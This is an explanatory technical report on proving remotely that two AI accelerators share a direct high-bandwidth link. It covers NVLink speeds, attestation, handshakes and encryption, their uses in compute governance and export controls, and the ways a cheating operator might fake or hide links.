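# Proving that two AI accelerators share a direct high-bandwidth link

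## What is a direct high-bandwidth link between two accelerators?

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a data-center graphics processor (GPU) or one of Google's TPUs. Large AI models run on many accelerators. A group of accelerators can work almost as one machine only if they are joined by very fast connections, called scale-up links. The best-known scale-up link is NVLink, which NVIDIA builds into its data-center GPUs. AMD, Intel and others are developing a competitor, Ultra Accelerator Link. Data travels between groups over a slower scale-out network, which uses Ethernet or InfiniBand.

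Someone standing beside two chips with the manuals can check fairly easily whether a scale-up link joins them. Checking from far away is much harder because it relies on information from the chips and their owner. The claim that the link is "direct" is also ambiguous, because few GPUs in a modern system are wired straight to each other.

### Why accelerators exchange data

One reason is that a large model doesn't fit in one accelerator's memory. A Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's current generation, has 288 GB, according to NVIDIA's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 such GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least four of these GPUs. Training takes more memory because the software also stores a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to adjust it) and other running totals.

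The other reason is that a single chip would take too long. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, give the example of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was trained on 2,048 of NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs for 21 days. One A100 would need about 118 years to do the same work.

How much data the chips exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. If every chip has a full copy of the model and a different batch of examples, the chips average their gradients once per training step. If engineers instead split each layer's matrices across the chips, each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must combine these results before the next layer can start. This happens at every layer, so engineers try to keep it on the fastest links they have. Mixture-of-experts models add a third pattern, because they send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks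 that may sit on different chips. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these sub-networks and sends each token to eight of them.

Serving a finished model also creates traffic. Many operators use one set of GPUs to read the prompt and another to generate the answer. The first set must send the second the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for every token of the prompt. Ganjihal (2026), in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference*, calculates the cache's size for Llama 3 70B and a prompt of 4,096 tokens: 2 (keys and values) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers per head × 4,096 tokens × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 GB per request. Sending it would take 2.9 milliseconds over NVLink 4 and 52 milliseconds over InfiniBand. Ganjihal calculated these times from link rates and did not measure them, but the cache size follows directly from the model's design.

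### NVLink, PCIe and the network

PCIe is the general-purpose connection inside a server, joining the host CPU to GPUs, storage drives and network cards. Two GPUs in one server can exchange data over PCIe through the CPU or a PCIe switch. Between servers, data usually travels from the first GPU to a network card, across one or more network switches, and through a second network card to the other GPU. NVLink bypasses all of this equipment. Zhang and colleagues describe each link as two one-way sublinks. A program on one GPU can use the link to copy a block of data to another GPU or to read that GPU's memory in place.

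NVIDIA quotes NVLink speeds in bytes per second and adds the two directions together, whereas makers of network cards quote bits per second in one direction. A byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gbit/s card carries 50 GB/s each way, or 100 GB/s in total. Counting both directions for each, NVLink 5, at 1.8 TB/s, is 18 times as fast as 400 Gbit/s Ethernet. NVIDIA's Blackwell documentation gives the ratio as 36 because it compares NVLink's two-way speed with Ethernet's one-way speed. The same correction reduces Ganjihal's 72-fold gap between NVLink 4 and a 100 Gbit/s connection to 36-fold.

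Measured delays are scarcer. In *Move the Query, Not the Cache*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) had one GPU write a single byte to another and timed the round trip 200 times after 50 warm-up runs. The table lists their results beside the rougher delays that Ganjihal assumes. The bandwidths are nominal rates per accelerator, and a dash means neither work gives a figure for that link.

| Link | One-way bandwidth | Two-way bandwidth | Round trip measured by Ma and colleagues | Delay assumed by Ganjihal |
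|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 4 (H100, H200) | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.2 µs | under 1 µs |
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | – | under 1 µs |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | 1,500 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s | – | – |
| PCIe 5, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 4.8 µs | about 2 µs |
| PCIe 6, 16 lanes | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s | – | – |
| 200 Gbit/s network card | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 16 µs | – |
| 400 Gbit/s network card | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s | – | about 5 µs |
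| 800 Gbit/s network card | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s | – | – |
| 1,600 Gbit/s network card | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s | – | – |

The 16-microsecond network delay is probably high. The cluster ran an older driver, and Ma and colleagues note that other H100 systems have shown delays from a few microseconds to a few tens of microseconds. The delay did not depend on whether the two servers were connected to the same network switch or were in different parts of the network, which suggests that most of it arises in the GPUs, the network cards and their software rather than in transit between the servers.

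NVIDIA's launch article for the Rubin platform listed NVLink 6 at 3.6 TB/s per GPU, but in October 2026 the company cut the figure to 3 TB/s. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) quotes an NVIDIA representative who called the earlier numbers preliminary targets and the new ones what the system sustains in volume production. A speed test with a pass mark based on the launch figure would now fail genuine hardware. The launch article also lists PCIe generation 6 for Rubin, but ServeTheHome, covering the Hot Chips conference in 2026, describes a generation 5 interface.

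A newer GPU's network connection can be faster than an older GPU's scale-up links. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a repost of NVIDIA's launch material, lists 1,600 Gbit/s of network-card capacity per Rubin GPU, which is 200 GB/s each way. The V100, a GPU from 2017, had six NVLinks of 25 GB/s each way, for a total of 150 GB/s each way. One therefore needs to know the generation of chip at each end to distinguish a scale-up link from a network by speed.

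### Most linked GPUs meet at a switch

Early NVLink machines ran wires directly from GPU to GPU. Zhang and colleagues worked on two of them. One was an NVIDIA DGX-1 with eight P100 GPUs. Each GPU had four links, so it could connect directly to at most four of the other seven. The other was a Google cloud server whose eight V100s formed a ring, with three links between neighbours. Two GPUs in the same server could therefore have no wire between them.

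Some small groups of GPUs are still wired directly to each other. The H100 cluster that Ma and colleagues used has four GPUs per board and no switch chip. Each H100 has 18 links, six to each of the other three GPUs, so a GPU rated at 450 GB/s one-way can send only 150 GB/s to any one of them. NVIDIA also sells a four-GPU version of Rubin, the NVL4, in which an NVLink bridge joins the chips.

Wiring GPUs directly to each other leaves fewer links per pair as the group grows. With eight GPUs on a board, each GPU would have to divide its 18 links among seven neighbours, leaving two or three per pair. In a rack of 72, it could connect directly to at most 18 of its 71 neighbours. The standard eight-GPU H100 and H200 boards therefore run every GPU's links into switch chips, which forward each packet to the GPU it is addressed to. This lets a GPU send at its full rate to one neighbour or spread its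 traffic across all seven.

The 72-GPU rack applies the same design to a whole cabinet. 3DTested's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* counts nine NVLink 6 switches between the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack. At current speeds, the GPUs' combined bandwidth is 216 TB/s, counting both directions. NVIDIA markets the rack as a single accelerator, but every NVLink path between two of its GPUs passes through a switch. If "direct" ruled out switches, the most tightly connected AI hardware on sale would have no direct links between its GPUs.

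### What counts as direct

The definition must include those switches but exclude ordinary networks. Here, a direct link is a path between the scale-up ports of two accelerators that contains only cable, connectors, signal repeaters and declared switches of the same fabric. A fabric is a set of links and switches that share one protocol. A relay is an undeclared device or network that carries messages between two chips so that they seem directly linked.

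A plain cable meets the definition, and so do the copper traces on a circuit board. The definition sets no limit on length, which matters little for copper but much more for optical fibre.

A direct link may also include a signal repeater. High-speed electrical signals fade within a short distance, and a repeater cleans them up and sends them on. It is allowed because it has one input and one output for each direction of traffic and emits the same bits it receives. A device that stores data, alters it or diverts it to another network is a relay, even if it is labelled a repeater.

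A link through an NVLink switch counts as direct if the operator has declared the switch. The verifier has to know that the switch is there and how the operator has set it up because a switch, unlike a repeater, can send the same packet to any of several destinations depending on its settings. A switch need not add much delay. Ma and colleagues measured a delay of 1.6 microseconds between two A100s through an NVLink switch and 1.2 microseconds between two directly wired H100s, though the GPUs came from different generations, so the difference is not due to the switch alone.

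A path through the host CPU does not count as a direct link. In most servers, data on that path leaves the accelerator through the PCIe port, not a scale-up port. In recent NVIDIA systems, two GPUs could exchange data through the CPU much faster, because a separate connection, NVLink-C2C, links each pair of Rubin GPUs to a Vera CPU at 1.8 TB/s, about seven times the PCIe 6 rate. This path still doesn't count because a CPU, unlike a switch, runs general-purpose software that can do anything with the data passing through it.

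A path through two network cards is not a direct link either, whatever its speed. Nor is a path through a third GPU, which was one way for GPUs in the early eight-GPU machines to communicate when they weren't wired to each other. These exclusions are partly a matter of choice, and someone who cares only about what the two chips can achieve together might accept a fast indirect path. But a test of wiring needs a cutoff, and this one allows equipment that only moves packets within one fabric and excludes equipment that can do something else with them.

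### Signatures, nonces, roots of trust and attestation

Nearly every method for testing a link remotely builds on a few cryptographic tools. In these methods, a prover makes a claim and a verifier tests it.

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature, a short string of data, from the message and the key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the secret key. Changing a single bit of the message makes the check fail.

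A signature alone does not show when the holder made it, so a cheat could record an old signed message and send it again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it generates for one use only, and demands a signature over it. An old recording will fail this check because it contains the wrong number.

The root of trust is a small part of the chip that holds the chip's secret key. When the chip powers up, the root of trust also checks that the firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, is genuine before it runs. The manufacturer typically sets up the key at the factory and signs the matching public key to vouch for it. All the chip's other security claims depend on the root of trust, because an attacker who extracts the secret key can sign anything in the chip's name from any computer.

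In attestation, the verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a signed statement of its identity, firmware and settings that includes the nonce. The verifier checks the signature and compares the firmware with a list of approved versions. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support attestation and can encrypt their NVLink traffic.

Testing a link takes an extra step because the remote verifier has no physical access to the cable. One accelerator has to test the other and report the result. The verifier therefore also depends on the testing chip, and it uses attestation to check whether that chip is running the firmware that performs the test properly.

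### Identity, distance and capacity

The statement "these two chips share a link" combines three claims: which device is at the other end, how far away it is, and how much data the path can carry. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

If accelerator A sends a fresh nonce out of its NVLink port and receives a valid signature over it from accelerator B, the signature shows that B's key took part in the exchange. It doesn't show that the link is direct, because it would be equally valid if the messages had been relayed over a long distance.

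The time a signal takes to travel between two accelerators limits how far apart they can be, since no signal travels faster than light and every device in the path adds delay. Being close proves little about the connection, however, because two GPUs in neighbouring servers can be a few centimetres apart and connected only through the scale-out network.

Light traffic does not reveal a link's capacity. Ma and colleagues sent the same small exchange, the size a model needs while generating text, over five kinds of connection, including PCIe 4, NVLink 4 and InfiniBand. It took between 31 and 48 microseconds on all of them. The program issued its data through a single small unit of work on the GPU, which could not send more than about 25 GB/s over any of the links, so most of NVLink's capacity stayed idle. Distinguishing the fast links from the slow ones would have required a transfer large enough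 to fill the path.

The tester still has to know what bandwidth to expect. On the four-GPU H100 board, a threshold of 450 GB/s would fail two chips directly connected by six working NVLink links. A threshold of 150 GB/s would pass them, but it could also pass a relay, since one 1,600 Gbit/s network card can carry 200 GB/s. Such a relay would have to take its data from the H100's NVLink ports, because the chip's PCIe port is limited to 64 GB/s.

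## Who needs the proof, and who might cheat?

How strict a link test has to be depends on who asks for it and what the operator would gain by cheating.

### Who would ask

A cloud customer who runs a valuable model on rented GPUs wants to keep its weights, the numbers it learned in training, secret from the cloud company. Confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data in use, already provides much of this secrecy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, the PCIe connection to the GPUs and the NVLink traffic between them. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A relay on such a link could not read the data it carried. The customer might still want to test the link, because a company could charge for a 72-GPU rack and supply GPUs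 joined by an ordinary network. Customers who run their own programs on the machine would probably notice the slower speed, so they need a formal proof less than its other users do.

A regulator might want to check that a cluster matches its operator's declaration. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting requirements for cloud clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 Gbit/s. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the order was revoked in January 2025, and that the US, the EU and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures with no independent technical check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can report truthfully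 on some of its chips and leave out the rest. Knowing which accelerators were connected would help show whether a report is complete.

States that agree to limit AI training would want evidence that the other parties are complying. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) considers an agreement that lets companies serve existing models but not train large new ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists three ways to undermine chip-based checks on such an agreement: interfering with the chips during manufacture, diverting them to a secret data centre, and tampering with them inside a known one. A link test would help most against diversion, because a chip at a secret site cannot respond to its declared neighbours as quickly as a chip in the same rack can.

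Finally, an exporter might want to sell accelerators that work together as a small group but cannot join a larger one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, asked the public for technical proposals of this kind in October 2023. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data quickly among themselves but send or receive no more than 1 GB/s across the product's boundary (BIS, 2023). The devices would sign messages to one another with keys held in a tamperproof root of trust. Chips sold this way might be exempt from the export restrictions.

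### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed this idea in 2024 and called it the "fixed set". Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit them with introducing it, although the BIS request had outlined it in 2023.

In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod and authorises each one to connect only to the others in that pod. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an added chip, and stop working if they find any. Data can leave the pod only at a low rate, which makes it hard to combine several pods for a large training run.

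The adjustable cap, which needs no predefined pod, limits how many other chips each chip will communicate with. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to that number. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data. The chips also check the cap periodically, and if the trusted body has lowered it, they restrict or shut down some of their connections.

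A cap on each chip's neighbours does not by itself limit the size of a cluster. In a ring of 10,000 chips, each has only two neighbours, yet data can pass from any chip to any other. O'Gara and colleagues also describe the cap as a limit on the total number of connected chips, which would rule out the ring, but to check that limit, someone would have to map the whole cluster. They explain that a server's CPU can detect its own PCIe and network connections but may have no information about the wider layout, while network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly attached to them.

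Both schemes therefore start with each chip identifying its neighbours, and a verifier would have to assemble a map from many local reports. Cluster-management software already gives operators a map, but the operator could alter it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves an accelerator, so that whoever hands out the decryption keys decides which chips can communicate. They noted in 2025 that the H100 had dedicated hardware for encrypting PCIe traffic but that NVLink would probably need its own. Blackwell's NVLink encryption now provides part of the necessary hardware.

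Current export rules do not use either scheme to select chips. A January 2026 BIS rule allowed case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China and Macau. It selects the chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth, neither of which limits how many chips a buyer can join together. rebuilding.tech's policy proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would widen controls on chips that lack a security certificate. It lists sale in fixed sets among the features that could help a chip earn one.

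### Open questions about attesting a group

O'Gara and colleagues end their account of cluster checks with research questions, several about extending attestation from one chip to a group. The most basic is how a remote party could attest that a fixed set of chips is intact and detect tampering with it. Seventy-two valid attestation reports show that 72 genuine chips exist, but not that the chips share a rack or that no other chips are attached to them.

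They also ask how to identify different kinds of device securely and combine their separate attestations into one system. A pod contains CPUs, switches and network cards as well as accelerators, often from different companies. If a switch cannot attest to its settings, a verifier can check every accelerator and still not know where that switch sends their data.

Chips in large clusters fail often enough that the owner's pods would shrink if the membership list were permanent. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether there is a secure way to update the list. An owner could exploit any replacement procedure to add an extra chip, by reporting a working chip as broken and keeping both it and its replacement. To prevent this, the other chips in the pod would at least have to stop accepting the old chip's key, and someone might have to collect the old chip.

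The adjustable cap depends on whether a regulator can change limits remotely after manufacture without giving a moderately resourced attacker an easy way to do the same. O'Gara and colleagues also leave open whether management software, switches or the accelerators themselves should do the checking. The choice matters because each can monitor a different part of the cluster and gives the operator different opportunities to interfere.

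### Faked links and hidden links

An operator can fake a link so that scattered chips pass for a single declared machine. It can also hide a link so that a large machine passes for several small ones or appears to stay under a limit.

The cloud customer mainly fears a faked link, because they would pay for a fast machine and get a slow one. An exporter selling closed groups of chips mainly fears a hidden link, which the buyer could use to join many small groups into the large cluster that the export rules were meant to prevent. The exporter also has some reason to fear faked links. If a group works only when all its chips are present, a buyer who can fake links could send half the chips to someone else and keep both halves running.

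How an operator might cheat a regulator depends on the rule. An operator gains by hiding links if the rule limits cluster size, and by faking them if the regulator uses declared links to confirm that chips are at the declared site. States checking a treaty face both kinds of cheating, possibly from the same operator, who could fake links at the declared data centre to cover for chips that are secretly linked at another.

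Detecting a hidden link is harder in one respect. A successful test between two chips is evidence that they share a link, but no number of such tests shows that there are no other links. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into this problem with their software prototype, which monitors traffic between servers. They require the operator to attest both that the traffic figures are genuine and that the monitor covers every link between the servers.

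### What the operator controls

The operator is the party under suspicion, and it owns the building, the cables, the power supply, the clocks and the host software. It can swap a cable, insert a device into one, or delay and discard messages on their way to the verifier. If it slows the clock signal from the board, a chip that uses that signal to count time will undercount. It can also change any program on the host, which is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software-only monitor trivially spoofable.

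Confidential computing usually assumes a weaker attacker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, assumes an attacker who can watch and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), customers of AMD's system need not trust the cloud company's software, but they must trust the company not to physically attack the running hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), on attestation for large AI models, treats the GPU hardware as trusted and excludes physical attacks, including swapped GPUs. Someone renting from a reputable company can reasonably make these assumptions, but a treaty verifier cannot make them about a state that may be trying to cheat.

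A chip is honest if it runs genuine firmware and nobody else holds its keys. How much a test can prove depends on whether both chips are honest, only one is, or neither is.

If both accelerators, A and B, are honest, the operator cannot forge their signatures and can interfere only with their surroundings and whatever connects them. The main threat is relay fraud, in which the operator passes genuine messages between two distant chips. The signatures remain valid, so the verifier must rely on tests of delay and capacity.

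An operator who has stolen B's key can put an impostor that holds the key next to A while the real B works elsewhere. A still measures the delay correctly, but the delay now reflects the distance to the impostor. The verifier therefore learns only that something holding B's key is close to A. A large timed transfer adds a little more, because the impostor must receive data at the speed of a scale-up link.

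It would be worse if the stolen key were A's and only A did the testing, because the operator could then write the test report without running a test. If each chip tests the other, one of the two reports is still a real measurement, although the verifier can't tell which. For a fixed set of chips, even one stolen key is serious, because the honest chips would accept the impostor as a member and it could pass their data to chips outside the set.

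An operator who has both chips' keys can fake the whole exchange on an ordinary computer, including the random challenges, the signed answers and the recorded times, without a link or even an accelerator. No protocol between the two chips can prevent this, so the verifier has to rely on outside evidence, such as an inspection or a measuring device that the operator doesn't control. An operator who can make a chip run altered firmware and still attest to an approved version has much the same power as one who has stolen its key.

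### How safe the keys are

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to assume that a chip's key is safe from the chip's owner. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel server CPUs that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. The attack required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with the roughly $170,000 cited in earlier work. They also passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope.

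An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server CPUs derive their attestation keys. That result covers one generation of processors. Both cases concern CPUs, and an accelerator may protect its key better or worse. Still, the think tank CNAS warned in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that commercial security features, including those on AI chips, are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection.

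In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers robust hardware fixes for the CPU attacks unrealistic as of 2026 and proposes a partial remedy. Ordinary attestation does not show which organisation holds a machine, so a trusted organisation would sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its CPUs. A verifier could then reject a machine that an attacker keeps at home, even if the attacker has stolen that machine's key. This helps a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security, but not a regulator who suspects the company itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

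Another approach is to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. CNAS suggests that chips that retain evidence of tampering could be secure enough where inspectors can examine them periodically. Ansari likewise considers the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification work a better standard than absolute tamperproofing. Detectability deters operators who fear being caught, but not those willing to break the agreement openly.

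States may also distrust the chip designers. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one built by each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. If each processor also had its own key, an owner would have to steal both keys to impersonate the chip. The two blocs would still need to agree on a secure enclosure for the mechanism that compares the outputs.

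How much protection the keys offer depends on how many of them a cheating operator needs. Aarne and Petrie expect that evading rules on AI development would require compromising many chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could be enough to bridge separate clusters. The second estimate is the safer basis for a limit on links, because an operator can still afford an expensive attack if it has to succeed only a few times.

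### False acceptance and false rejection

A test makes a false acceptance when it passes two chips that do not share a direct link, and a false rejection when it fails two that do. When the claim is instead that no undeclared link exists, a false acceptance means missing such a link, and a false rejection means accusing an operator who has none.

Engineers can measure the false rejection rate by running the test many times on genuine hardware. The false acceptance rate is harder to establish because it depends on how the operator cheats. A test that detects every relay its designers built may miss a faster one, so the rate means little without a description of the attacks they tried.

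Even a low false rejection rate causes trouble when there are many pairs to test. A 72-GPU rack has 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs of accelerators. If a test wrongly fails one genuine pair in 1,000, checking every pair once will produce about 2.6 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%.

Repeating each failed test once would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.003 per rack, again assuming independent errors, but it would also give a cheating operator a second try. If a relay has a 1% chance of passing one test, its chance of passing at least one of two is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Repetition also wouldn't prevent false alarms that have the same cause each time, such as a speed threshold set higher than genuine links can sustain.

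## What does a cryptographic handshake over the link prove?

A cryptographic handshake can help establish which device is at the other end of a link. The two devices exchange a few short messages, prove that they hold certain secret keys, and agree on new keys for encrypting what they send next. Web browsers perform a handshake with every secure site they visit. For chips, the usual standard is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from an industry body called DMTF. NVIDIA's GPUs, its NVLink 6 switch chip, and several of its network cards use SPDM, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

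### From certificates to session keys

In SPDM, one device (the requester) starts the exchange and the other (the responder) answers. If accelerator A is the requester and accelerator B the responder, a handshake over their own link would go as follows:

1. A and B agree on a version of the protocol and on the algorithms they will use.
2. B sends its certificates. These link B's public key to the manufacturer through a chain of signatures, which A checks against a manufacturer's key that it already holds.
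3. A sends a fresh nonce and a one-time public value for agreeing on a key.
4. B replies with a nonce and a public value of its own, and signs the exchange so far with its secret key.
5. A checks B's signature. If B also needs to identify A, then A sends its own certificates and signs the exchange too.
6. Both chips compute the same shared secret and derive session keys from it.

The public values in steps 3 and 4 belong to a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, the chips start from a public number g and a large public prime p. A picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. B picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. A then raises B's value to the power a, B raises A's value to the power b, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper sees both public values but cannot feasibly compute the shared result.

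Diffie–Hellman alone does not identify anyone. A device in the middle could run one exchange with A and another with B, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything they send each other. B's signature in step 4 prevents this because it covers the public values. If the device in the middle replaces B's value with its own, the values A sent and received will differ from the ones B signed, and A's check will fail.

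NVIDIA's H100 contains most of the parts such a handshake needs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the design from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages. The factory burns a unique identity key into each chip, where only one security processor can read it. The chip signs its attestation reports with a second key derived from that identity. It also performs an SPDM handshake with the CPU, which runs the GPU's driver, and derives session keys from the shared secret. However, the H100 uses this handshake to protect its PCIe connection, not to identify another GPU.

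### Encrypting each packet

A handshake covers only the moment when it takes place. After B answers, the operator could unplug it and connect something else. If A and B encrypt all their later traffic with the session keys, the replacement cannot read A's data or send anything that A will accept.

PCIe has a standard for this, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The two devices set up their keys through an SPDM session and then protect each packet with AES-GCM, which encrypts the contents and computes a short tag from the packet and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the packet if the tags differ.

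*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA uses the same cipher, with 256-bit keys, between the CPU and the GPU. Each message needs a 96-bit number that never repeats under the same key. Each end derives this number from its own count of messages, so the receiver never relies on a number supplied by the sender. If an attacker resends a recorded packet, the receiver's count has already advanced and the tag no longer matches. Missing or out-of-order packets cause the same failure, but a late packet passes if it arrives in order.

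IDE can protect traffic between two neighbouring ports, or between two devices with PCIe switches in the path. In the second case, each switch reads the packet's address, which IDE leaves unencrypted, and forwards the packet without holding any key. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that a switch between the CPU and the GPU must support this forwarding for the two to use IDE. Forwarding encrypted packets is therefore normal behaviour under the standard.

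IDE has also had flaws. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security vulnerabilities, warned that the flaws might let an attacker with physical or low-level access make a receiver accept stale or corrupted data. Manufacturers need to implement a correction to the PCIe 6.0 standard and issue new firmware. A verifier who relies on IDE would have to check that both ends run a corrected version.

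Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) has a comparable security layer, called UALinkSec, which encrypts and authenticates the traffic between accelerators. It is defined in the first UALink specification, from April 2025. UALink connects accelerators through switches, so its encrypted packets also have to remain valid after a switch forwards them.

### What NVIDIA's topology check compares

Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, have no dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, a unit called the copy engine encrypts the data on one GPU, and another copy engine decrypts it on the receiving GPU. Because this slows some programs down, NVIDIA introduced a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer's virtual machine a whole server with eight GPUs and four NVLink switches. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the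 GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plain text. It treats NVLink as part of the trusted system, which NVIDIA had not done before.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read the NVLink data. The attacker would need a protocol analyser for a proprietary link, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These obstacles are serious for a data thief but less so for an operator who owns the boards and has months to work on them.

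In this mode, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the verifier program counts the devices, attests the GPUs, attests the switches and then runs a "topology check" to confirm that the devices are connected in the expected configuration. The document does not define what the program compares in this check, but NVIDIA's lists of claims, which are single facts that the verifier reports about a device, give a good indication. *GPU Claims* includes an optional list of a GPU's interfaces to NVLink switches, and *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional identifier for the switch and a list of its interfaces to GPUs.

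The check probably compares these lists. Every GPU on the board connects to every switch, so each GPU should list the four attested switches and each switch should list the eight attested GPUs. Each of the 32 GPU–switch connections should therefore appear in both the GPU's list and the switch's list. The table shows who vouches for each piece of evidence.

| Item | Who signs it |
|---|---|
| A GPU's report, with the nonce and its firmware measurements | The GPU |
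| A switch's report, with the nonce and its firmware measurements | The switch |
| Certificates for the keys of GPUs and switches | NVIDIA |
| Approved firmware measurements | NVIDIA |
| Confirmation that nobody has revoked a certificate | NVIDIA's certificate-status service |
| Each device's list of its neighbours | Probably the device, as part of its report |
| Result of the topology check | No device; the verifier program works it out |

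A successful check is good evidence that the server has the layout NVIDIA intended if nobody has interfered with the links, but weaker evidence if the operator has. The nonces do not need to cross NVLink, because the program collects its evidence through the server's GPU and switch drivers or, as NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* explains, from previously saved files. Only the neighbour lists in this evidence concern the links themselves. If a device learns its neighbour's identifier from an unprotected message over the link, equipment in the path could relay a genuine identifier from far away or insert a false one.

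In the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the program also collects the evidence in two batches, generating one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. This produces twelve separately signed reports, and no signature covers the whole server. A remote verifier should therefore ask for all twelve reports and repeat the comparison, because the operator could alter the program to print "success" regardless of the evidence.

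Attesting a switch may not cover its settings. According to NVIDIA's list of what each component signs in the GB200 rack's switch tray, the NVLink switch's root of trust signs the switch's firmware image. A verifier would also need a signed copy of the forwarding tables, which determine where the switch sends packets.

Verification still depends on NVIDIA when another company's service performs it. Intel's service, for example, can check GPU evidence locally, but it gets the approved firmware measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA.

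### Who holds the keys to an encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which one virtual machine uses up to eight of them with NVLink encrypted. Software support came later. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer could not get NVLink to work in this mode at first, but later confirmed that it worked on eight-GPU B200 systems with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

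NVIDIA is extending confidential computing from the server to the rack with the Vera Rubin NVL72. In a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said the difficulty is attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system.

Encryption is useful for a link test only if the keys belong to identified chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not explain which component creates the NVLink keys, or whether one GPU checks another's certificate before accepting a shared key. Outside researchers have little information about the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes most of it as closed, and its experiments used one H100 at a time because the test machine did not support confidential computing across several GPUs.

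There are two plausible designs. In the first, each pair of GPUs runs its own handshake, which ties each key directly to two certificates. In the second, the driver on the CPU attests every GPU and then sends matching keys to each pair over its existing SPDM sessions with them. The second design would require less new functionality in the GPUs, but the tie between a key and a chip's identity would depend on the driver.

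That dependence is harmless for a cloud customer, whose own virtual machine runs the driver. But when the verifier is a regulator, the operator under inspection may control that machine. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so the operator could modify the driver to copy the link keys and give them to an undeclared device. To rule this out, the verifier would need the driver and the rest of the virtual machine's software to be attested with the CPU's attestation key, but Chuang and colleagues have extracted such keys from Intel CPUs.

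Session keys limit how long an identification lasts. According to NVIDIA's (2025) operations guide for its confidential-computing products, the session keys between driver and GPU are lost when the driver shuts down. The GPU then cannot start a new session until a reset has wiped it. If NVLink keys work the same way, a verifier could treat the old evidence as expired after each reset and require a new handshake.

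### What encryption costs

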